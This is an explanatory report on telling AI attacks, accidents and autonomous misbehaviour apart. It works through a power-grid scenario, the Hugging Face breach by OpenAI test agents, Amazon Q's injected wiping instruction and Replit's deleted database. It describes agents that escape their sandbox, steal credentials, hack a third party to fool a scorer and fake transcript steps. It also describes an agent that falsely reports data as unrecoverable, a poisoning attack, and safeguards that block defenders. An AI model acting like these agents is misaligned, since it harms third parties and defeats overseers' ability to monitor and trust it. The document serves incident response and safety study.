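# Deciding whether an AI incident is an attack, an accident or autonomous misbehaviour

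## Three possible origins, and why the answer decides who leads

An AI incident is an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system harms or could harm people or property. This is roughly the definition in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies. Responders have to repair the damage and find the incident's origin, meaning what set off the harmful action.

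An incident's origin has become harder to establish since companies began giving work to agents, which *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes as AI tools with the power to act on their own. A model alone produces text. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, a mailbox or a control panel, to pursue a goal. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the operator is whoever runs the agent at the time of the incident. One company is sometimes both.

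### Two questions

The possible origins differ in who directed the harmful action (the operator, an adversary or nobody) and in whether the system departed from its instructions.

An incident is an attack if an adversary directed the action. The adversary may use their own AI system as a tool or subvert someone else's. They can subvert a system by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the system reads, or by planting a backdoor in a model, which is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A subverted system still follows instructions, but they come from the wrong person. An incident is also an attack if an operator deliberately causes harm with their own system.

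An accident has no adversary, and the system stays within its instructions. The harm comes from a fault, a misconfiguration or a human error. Autonomous misbehaviour is a significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary told the system to take. Since October 2026, US agencies have had an official term for much the same thing, "SI control incident", which covers significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Some incidents have a compound origin, which combines two or all three of attack, accident and autonomous misbehaviour.

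The border between accident and autonomous misbehaviour is the least clear because it depends on the agent's instructions. An agent that misreads a diagram and switches off the wrong machine has caused an accident, whereas one that switches off a machine it was told to leave alone, to get closer to its goal, has misbehaved autonomously. An order such as "protect the equipment at all costs" makes the two hard to distinguish, and much of the blame then shifts to the person who wrote it.

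SI stands for "super intelligence" and, for now, means the same as AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, and executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". He had complained that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new one. Until then, the order changes the terminology but not the legal scope, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. Older US documents use "AI", so readers will see both terms.

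Others have sorted AI incidents differently. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) sketched two categories for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In the first, the AI system is the object of an attack. In the second, it is the subject, and causes harm through misuse or malfunction. The second category includes foreign hackers who use a model to run their operations, a model that invents facts, and a model that earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. This grouping may be sensible for technical guidance, but it is much less useful for deciding whom to call, because it puts the hackers in with the faulty software. NIST's later plans make more distinctions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part for cybersecurity incidents, a possible second part for misuse and malfunction,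 and a separate document for agents that act outside their task.

Brennen divides incidents by whether an attacker was involved. In 2021, In-Q-Tel analysed 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found no attacker in 95 per cent. That figure is not a reliable guide to the next case, because hardly any of those systems were agents in today's sense, and "no attacker" covers both accidents and autonomous misbehaviour.

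### A power grid at night

Suppose an AI agent does the night-time switching for a regional power grid. The grid company, which is the operator, bought the agent from a developer in another country that has sold the same model to four other grid companies and a water utility. At 2:10 one morning, the agent disconnects eleven substations, and 180,000 homes and a hospital lose power. The dispatcher opens the log and finds eleven valid commands under the agent's own credentials. There is no intrusion alarm or error message.

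At least three explanations fit that log. Somebody may have hidden an instruction in a maintenance ticket that the agent read at two o'clock. A contractor may have entered a transformer's limit in the wrong units the afternoon before, and the agent followed its orders to disconnect anything above its limit. Or the agent may have been told to keep overload alarms down and not to cut off customers without human approval, but used a maintenance command that skips the approval step.

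If the company believes it is under attack, it calls the police and the national cybersecurity agency within the first hour and assumes the intruder is still inside. The investigators then choose between surveillance, which means watching the intruder's access for a while to learn where else it leads, and interdiction, which means cutting it at once. Brennen thinks an incident policy should already give guidance on this choice. In hours two to four they copy disks and logs under a chain of custody, a written record of everyone who handled each item, because a court may ask for it. They also read every ticket and email the agent processed, and they tell few people. By hour six intelligence officers are comparing the hidden text with earlier intrusions, and the other grid companies may have had a confidential warning.

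An accident calls for engineers. The company takes the agent out of service and calls the developer, whose engineers log in remotely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists steps for security incidents that work equally well for a repair: the operator disables the affected application, and the developer goes back to a known safe version of the model or restricts what the agent can do. By hour four somebody has found the wrong unit, and by hour six the company has corrected it, informed the energy regulator and begun to debate whether to switch the agent back on in the morning. Nobody has a reason to keep the incident secret, and the other customers should hear quickly what to check.

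If the model misbehaved on its own, the other copies of it are the urgent concern. They have done nothing wrong yet, but they have the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves), and a copy with a similar task may find a similar way round its limits. The responders therefore try to stop every running copy in the first hour or two, including those at the four other grid companies and the water utility. Probably only the developer has the customer list and the means to do this. Disconnecting one machine may not even stop the agent that caused the blackout. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop made this point about agents with access to several tools and services. So the responders also revoke the agent's credentials and search for anything it left running. Then they ask the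 developer for its records of the model's exact version, test history and tool calls. These records may be irreplaceable, because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions and a rerun may not reproduce the night's events. At hour six, if all has gone well, the responders have a frozen copy of everything and nobody has restarted anything.

### Where the steps collide

Some early steps are right whatever caused the incident. Human dispatchers take over the switching, the hospital gets its power back, and somebody copies the logs before anyone touches the machines. Soon afterwards, the right steps start to depend on the cause.

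Going back to an earlier version of the software is a quick repair, but it can overwrite the state that detectives or the people studying the model need to examine. Stopping every copy of the model alerts an intruder that the company has noticed him, which ends the surveillance. It may also leave the water utility dependent on two night-shift workers who have not run the pumps by hand for a year, a needless risk if the cause was a wrong unit on one transformer in another region. Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, similarly warns that responders who cannot observe why a system decided as it did may fail to grasp how far the damage extends, and then suspend far too much. Waiting can do as much harm if the other copies do behave the same way.

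The grid company also has to decide, at about three in the morning, whether to let the developer's engineers log in, and the answer depends on what caused the incident. If it was an accident, they are the people best placed to help, and the company gives them full access. If it was an attack, the intruder may have come in through their remote connection. If the model acted by itself, they hold the records the inquiry depends on, and their employer has a strong interest in what those records contain.

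Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, explains why one method cannot serve for every incident. An accidental loss of control ends when someone breaks the connection that sustains it, so he recommends automatic cut-outs like the trading halts on stock markets. A system that works against its responders adapts to what they do, so he recommends deliberate, authorised escalation. He calls this second case "adversarial", meaning that the AI itself is the adversary, with no hostile outsider. He is also writing about catastrophes far larger than this incident. The reasoning seems sound, but he leaves detection and verification out of his scope while holding that the response should work even where they are poor. That is hard to reconcile with his two sets of tools, because choosing between them requires knowing which kind of incident it is, and the dispatcher does not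 know that at ten past two.

### Who takes charge

The lead agency is the public body that directs the response and settles disagreements between the other bodies involved. For an attack, it is normally the police, or an intelligence or defence agency if a foreign state is suspected. US policy already points that way. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. For an accident, a civilian regulator leads, here the energy regulator, and the operator and the developer do most of the work.

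Autonomous misbehaviour has no such obvious lead agency. Police and prosecutors look for a person, and nobody used the agent to black out the region. The energy regulator can give orders to the grid company, but it may have no power over a foreign developer, and it has none over a water utility. The offices that understand AI models best tend to have little power to give orders. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the US guidance of October 2026, under which companies report cybersecurity incidents to the police and the federal cybersecurity agency where the law requires it. They share information about control incidents voluntarily with one centre at NIST and another at the National Security Agency, but receiving these reports does not put either centre in charge.

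Governments have begun to include AI in their emergency planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In the United States, Trump has announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. If that body comes to handle incidents, an intelligence official will be the first to deal with some that involve no adversary. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a single government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate containment. This would avoid having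 to classify the incident first, and the proposal deserves consideration for its simplicity. In the grid example, though, a developer could meet the 24-hour deadline long after the first six hours had passed.

The origin will nearly always still be unknown when those hours are over. Brennen estimates that understanding why an AI system went wrong can take weeks, and wants every operator to have a short-term containment plan for the meantime. Governments have to cover the same period. Until the origin is known, some body will direct the response as provisional lead. If no one has chosen that body, it may well be whichever one the dispatcher had a phone number for.

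Two arrangements can limit the damage of choosing the wrong lead. A handover rule, fixed beforehand, sets out what evidence is needed to move the lead to another body and who decides. Parallel tracks let several bodies work at once on different tasks of the same incident, each leading its own. Without either, the first guess tends to stick. Detectives who have spent four hours looking for an intruder will find the contractor's late login suspicious. This is anchoring, the habit of judging later evidence by the first guess. Engineers who find the wrong unit may stop there and never open the maintenance tickets. This is premature closure, the habit of ending the search for other explanations once one fits.

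### Severity, liability and the attacker's name

The same 180,000 homes lose power whether the cause is an attack, an accident or autonomous misbehaviour, so the size of the harm is no evidence of its origin. Gruetzemacher's scheme separates severity from origin by applying the same three severity classes to both of its types of incident. Severity is a reasonable basis for deciding how high in government the matter goes and how much disruption responders can justify. A minister who hears that a hospital has lost power may well suspect an enemy first, but he would be inferring the origin from the severity.

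Legal liability follows different rules and is usually decided much later. A court could hold the grid company responsible for an attack if it handled credentials carelessly, or the developer responsible for an accident if its product was defective. It could also divide the blame. But the prospect of a lawsuit affects the investigation from the first hours. A National Law Review article advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations, where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which keeps such material out of an opponent's hands. This is prudent for the company, but it may slow the release of the records that would establish the incident's origin.

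Identifying the attacker, which security specialists call attribution, is a further step. Once investigators find the hidden instruction in the maintenance ticket, they know the incident is an attack, and the developer can let the agent's other copies run as long as nobody has sent the same ticket to other customers. Finding out who wrote the instruction may take months, and the answer may then move the lead from the police to the intelligence services. If the police have no suspect by morning, that is not evidence that the agent acted on its own.

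## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 intruders broke into its production systems, and the company reported to law enforcement that an unknown party had attacked it. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Nobody had directed them to Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages, collected login credentials that strangers had left exposed online, and uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers run their commands.

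The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the tasks with its usual safety filters off to measure the most its models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

### Warnings before the breach

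OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes several earlier episodes. In late May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents on the package server. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, which probes many machines for open connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package server, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, blocked the weak points and told the manufacturer. The tests resumed on 7 July.

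Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed warning signs or failed to act on them. That is only partly fair to the responders, who saw the July break-in and treated it as a software flaw. Patching a flaw fixes it, but the agents kept looking for another way out. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand the messages between agents.

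### 16 July: an unknown attacker

Hugging Face later traced the agents' activity from 02:28 universal time on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents got into its servers on Saturday 11 July. Early on Sunday a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that had done most to coordinate the break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, could not find out why. On Monday Hugging Face shut out the rest. It also contacted Modal, a cloud provider, because the agents had been working from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that a customer ran on Modal. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone.

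Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on 16 July. By then the company knew that an AI agent system had done the work from start to finish and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It said it did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. It wrote of an "attacker" and an "adversary", and supposed that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had broken or an unrestricted open-weight one, meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. Both guesses imply that a hostile person was running the agents, which was a sensible reading of a break-in with stolen credentials.

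Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement agencies about the breach. Reuters reported that the company had told the FBI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish whether or when the company had done so, and the FBI declined to comment. No public body appears to have directed the response at any stage.

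Security chiefs who contributed to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identified four signs that the intruder was an AI: parallel activity, repeated actions, invented content in the logs and routes that a human would not take. Such signs can distinguish software from a person at a keyboard, but not an agent following a criminal's orders from one that has left its task.

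### 20 July: the credentials match

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that it might be a victim. According to its technical report, OpenAI asked on 17 July whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

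On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server. Staff linked the requests to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore knew of an internal incident with misbehaving agents, while Hugging Face knew only that an unknown party had attacked it. On Monday, some journalists were still reporting only the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the case one of the first documented examples of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

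The same day, OpenAI's responders went through files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used as a depot. They found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, because its own investigators knew the intruder had taken them. Those investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server.

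These matches proved that the two companies were looking at one incident, but not, on their own, that OpenAI was its source, because a thief who had stolen from OpenAI and then from Hugging Face could have left the same traces. OpenAI could rule out a thief because it had started the test runs itself and had the transcripts, which recorded step by step what each agent did and wrote.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the case publicly on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and attributing it to its own models under test (OpenAI, 2026). Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It was not clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

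There was no agreed term for the incident. The Cloud Security Alliance called it an "autonomous AI attack" that no human directed, and Willison called it an "accidental attack". US agencies did not define a control incident until October. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which amounts to autonomous misbehaviour. Human errors contributed, since OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package server and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Autonomous misbehaviour still fits better than a compound origin, because the errors only made the break-in possible and the agents carried it out against their instructions.

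### The victim's log and the developer's records

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and sorted them into some 6,280 clusters. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it did this. While removing the agents, its staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the sandbox at Modal, matched them with the records of Hugging Face's servers and decoded most of the encrypted material. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 3,779 of the actions date from 9 July and 7,677 from 11 July. A good part of the log therefore covers events before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The company could know about these events only because the agents had left their logs where its staff could reach them, whereas a careful criminal might have deleted them.

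Hugging Face could tell from this log what the intruder had done, in what order, and which credentials it had taken, but it could not identify the model or the operator. The company described a single agent, whereas OpenAI's records contain hundreds. Hugging Face inferred that the motive was to steal the answers to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym, because the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to those tests.

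OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, their messages to each other and their starting instructions while the break-in was under way, but did not notice it. Its transcripts had gaps because the agents' containers (the closed environments they ran in) sometimes reset and wiped recent activity, and the transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on the two companies' timelines for much of the technical detail of what happened inside Hugging Face's systems.

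The gap between the two sets of records caused public confusion. The Record noted on 21 July that OpenAI attributed the break-in to stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face attributed it to a malicious dataset. Both were right, because the agents used exposed credentials to publish the dataset, which then gave them more credentials, according to OpenAI's August report.

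### Models that refused the evidence

Hugging Face wanted AI models to read the log because its staff could not reconstruct so many actions by hand. It first sent the material to leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not tell a responder from an attacker, blocked them. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which kept attack data and credentials inside the company. It estimated that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

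Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. This is good advice, although a small company may not have the hardware to run one. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted defenders. In the meantime, the safeguards held up an explanation that the police and everyone else were waiting for, and that could only come from the log. The METR and Redwood investigators ran into the same obstacle inside OpenAI at the end of July, and OpenAI had to give them a version of its model without the cyber filters.

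The Record wondered whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not found another model. OpenAI probably would have discovered that its agents had escaped, since its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July. But the match on 20 July depended on Hugging Face knowing exactly which credentials the intruder had taken.

### What the agents wrote about their motives

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their joint investigation on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information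 from the report. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but could not question the unreleased research model that made up about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

The investigators worked from two sources. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised on the package server, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This was too much for people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand.

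OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The attack began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended vulnerability, and agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the calculated flag would have been enough.

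The investigators classified the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour on 11 July, and counted every reason an agent gave. Ninety-seven said they wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30. Both companies had at first described the break-in as a theft of answers, but the investigators regard that as the lesser motive.

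They also found that the agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. One refused because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A Hugging Face employee had noticed similar restraint in the agent, which had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The transcripts do not support Forlini's suggestion, made a month before the investigation appeared, that the models may not have considered the work cheating.

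### How far to trust the reasoning

There are good reasons to take the agents' reasoning seriously. It is full of admissions, and the agents' conduct fits it. For example, one of the main coordinators of the work on the scorer seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found nothing useful there. The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, which makes them less likely to learn to write what an examiner would like.

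There is also reason for caution about the transcripts, because at least a fifth of the agents in them showed an interest in tampering with them. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, contain a faked step, where the agent appears to run one command but actually ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this, and they concede that better fakes would have been harder to find. In the passages they read, the agents were always trying to deceive the scorer, never a person. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that learns to hide its actions from a program could use the same skill on a human investigator.

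The figures on motive also depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged agents that included copies of itself. The investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no outright lies from the model, but were not confident they would have caught one. Readers outside OpenAI have even less evidence, because the company let the investigators quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word, and they had to paraphrase the others.

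These doubts affect the question of why the agents acted more than who directed them. In principle, an outsider could have steered the agents by posting on their message board, where anyone with access could use any name. To check whether their data was complete, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant traffic, which also leaves little room for an impostor. Detecting a backdoor in the model itself would take separate tests, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigators' brief.

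### If OpenAI had not looked, or not told

OpenAI discovered its part in the breach partly by luck. Agents set off the alert on 19 July by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says those attacks contributed nothing to the break-in at Hugging Face. Without them, the alert might never have gone off.

Hugging Face had meanwhile responded as the victim of an attack should, by closing the hole, replacing the credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. This protected Hugging Face, but the company did not know about the agents still running at OpenAI and so did nothing about them. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out, agents from a different unreleased model found the keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. OpenAI, the only party that could shut the agents down, then blocked ExploitGym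 and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use.

If OpenAI had stayed silent, the police would have had only the log, OpenAI's server name and five datasets about hacking tests. Competent investigators might have contacted OpenAI within weeks, but they would have been looking for a person, and the company could have presented itself as another victim. Schneier thinks the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would be "an international crisis". He is probably right, because a Chinese server name in the log would have looked like espionage and few people would have believed a denial from Beijing. He also asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. Intent would be hard to prove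 when no person at the company wanted the break-in, but the prospect of charges still gives the next developer a reason to stay silent.

OpenAI spoke up within a day of the match. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR wants companies to log all such cases and have outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the investigations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* went further, calling for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US investigator of transport accidents, has after a crash, and for a law to compel it if companies do not volunteer.

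The terms at OpenAI fell well short of that. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry, the strength of its safeguards or anything that happened after 13 July. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that some of their drafting and redaction choices were influenced by a worry that harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The public account of 13 to 20 July, the week in which the breach's origin came to light, therefore rests mainly on what OpenAI has chosen to say.

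## A sabotaged coding agent and a faulty one, July 2025

OpenAI could determine the origin of the Hugging Face breach because it had its agents' transcripts. A year earlier, investigators had to trace two smaller incidents from quite different records. An outsider put a data-wiping instruction into Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, and Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database after he had told it to change nothing. A user would have struggled to tell the two apart, because either way an assistant he had installed runs destructive commands under his login.

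### Amazon Q: an instruction from outside

Amazon's Q Developer writes and runs code on request. The extension that connects it to Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, had nearly one million installs (Toulas, 2025, *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*). On 13 July, somebody using the account name lkmanka58 added text to the extension's public code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software. The text told the assistant to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The next day the added code was gone from Amazon's files, and Amazon released a clean version, 1.85.0, about 31 hours after the bad one.

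The public learned of this on 23 July from 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker told the outlet that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". That evening AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), which said that somebody had attempted a "potentially unapproved" change and that no users were affected. On 25 July AWS revised the notice to acknowledge that the malicious code had gone out with the product, but said that a syntax error, a mistake in the code's grammar, had kept it from working. AWS also admitted that it had given a credential in its build system overly broad permissions.

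The sabotage probably did no damage, though some experts disputed whether Amazon could be so sure. The cloud consultant Corey Quinn, quoted in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, pointed out that the instruction would have recorded its deletions in a file on the machine it was wiping, where Amazon could not look. Amazon could not see its customers' disks, but its claim depends on the code, which anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can examine. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, gives the same explanation, that the code started when the editor did but the error kept it from calling the assistant. It rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10.

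The origin was clear from the public history of the code. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates each step to the second, using an independent archive of activity on GitHub. The account posted an angry complaint about Amazon Q on the morning of 13 July and added the wiping instruction that evening. A fault does not produce a plain-English instruction to delete a user's cloud resources, added by an account with no legitimate reason to change the code.

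How the hacker got in is less clear. The hacker claimed to have received administrator credentials after submitting a proposed change "from a random account" at the end of June. Zenity Labs searched the June records for lkmanka58 and found nothing, but the hacker may have used a different account.

### Replit: a deletion nobody ordered

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it. Around 18 July he reported that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He had told the agent to freeze all changes, but no technical control enforced the freeze. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function and it worked, so the lasting damage was small.

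Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised an inquiry. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Neither he nor Lemkin suggested that an outsider was involved.

Lemkin's conversation with the agent revealed the incident's origin. It contained his instruction to change nothing and, later, the agent's destructive command. By the definitions used here, that is autonomous misbehaviour, and Replit's failure to separate the databases is a human error that made it more harmful. Without Lemkin's instruction, the case would look much more like an accident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends instructions that clearly identify the scope of the task and its restrictions. The recommendation is meant to prevent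 incidents, but written limits also give investigators something to compare the agent's actions with.

### The agent's explanation of its error

When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had panicked on seeing what looked like an empty database. This explanation is weak evidence, though much of the press coverage treated it as a confession. A model asked why it did something has the text of the conversation to work from, but no memory of the computation that produced the command. It writes an explanation that fits the text, and a person in that position might say they had panicked. The agent's claim that the data could not be recovered could be checked, and it was false.

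Even the reasoning that a model writes before it answers can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. An agent that follows a hidden instruction may therefore give a sincere-sounding account that doesn't mention the instruction. The agents at OpenAI were unusually frank, but METR and Redwood could compare their words with their conduct. An agent's account of its own error is useful as a lead, but investigators should confirm it from records that the agent did not write.

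### Records of the model and the software

Investigators have to find something an adversary put into the system and show that it caused the harm before they can call an incident tampering. Calling it a malfunction is harder because it depends on how complete the records are. They have to explain the harm without an adversary and be reasonably sure that they would have found evidence of one if there had been one.

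A quick first check is whether the model that ran is the one the developer released. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. If the hash of the running copy differs from the published one, somebody has altered or replaced the weights since release. This may have been the operator, who is entitled to train the model further on its own data. If the hashes match, investigators can rule out later tampering, but not a backdoor that an adversary planted during training, because the developer would then have published the hash of a corrupted model. Comparing Amazon's software with the official release would have found nothing wrong for the same reason, since customers who installed version 1.84.0 had the exact file Amazon issued. Operators who use a model on the developer's servers have no weights to check.

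The history of releases and configuration records the model's standing instructions, its permissions, the tools connected to it and the code that links them. Investigators compare the last version that behaved normally with the one that did not. Zenity Labs did this with versions 1.83.0 and 1.84.0 and found the malicious addition. In the Replit case, the configuration would explain why an agent working on a development task could reach live data. The history also shows which account made a change, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. The Amazon hacker had reused the description of another developer's genuine change, and Zenity Labs could not tell whether that developer was a bystander. A careless change by an authorised engineer can also look identical to a malicious one.

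Such histories can disappear quickly. The blog mbgsec (2025), where Zenity's timeline first appeared, reported that the hacker's account and the code collections it owned vanished within a day of the blog's author looking at them. The changes to Amazon's code remained available because the archive had kept their identification numbers, which lead to the code even after someone deletes the label pointing to it. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing traces of the hacker from GitHub. Taking malicious text off a public site is defensible, but the company should keep a full copy for investigators and say that it has one.

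Training-data records list which versions of which datasets went into a model and who could alter them, so they are the natural place to look for data poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training material to change a model's behaviour. An unexplained addition to a dataset is good grounds for suspicion. A clean-looking record is much weaker evidence that no poisoning took place, because the contamination can be tiny. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model had trained on some twenty times more clean text than the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and more dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant. Even so, nobody is likely to find 250 bad documents among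 hundreds of millions by reading.

The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises companies to keep inventories of their datasets, model files, prompts and software dependencies. It also lists retraining or patching the model among the recovery steps. Investigators should have a copy of the original model before anyone retrains or patches it.

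### Records of what the agent read and did

If prompt injection is possible, the most important record is the complete text that the agent received, including user messages, emails, tickets, web pages and tool output. US agencies treat actions that follow injected text as instructed, so finding such text can decide how they classify the incident. The record needs to contain the text itself, not just a link, because an adversary can edit a web page afterwards. A hidden instruction shows that somebody tried to steer the agent, but the agent may have ignored it and gone wrong for another reason. If investigators find no instruction, they have ruled out prompt injection only to the extent that the record is complete and they can recognise disguised instructions.

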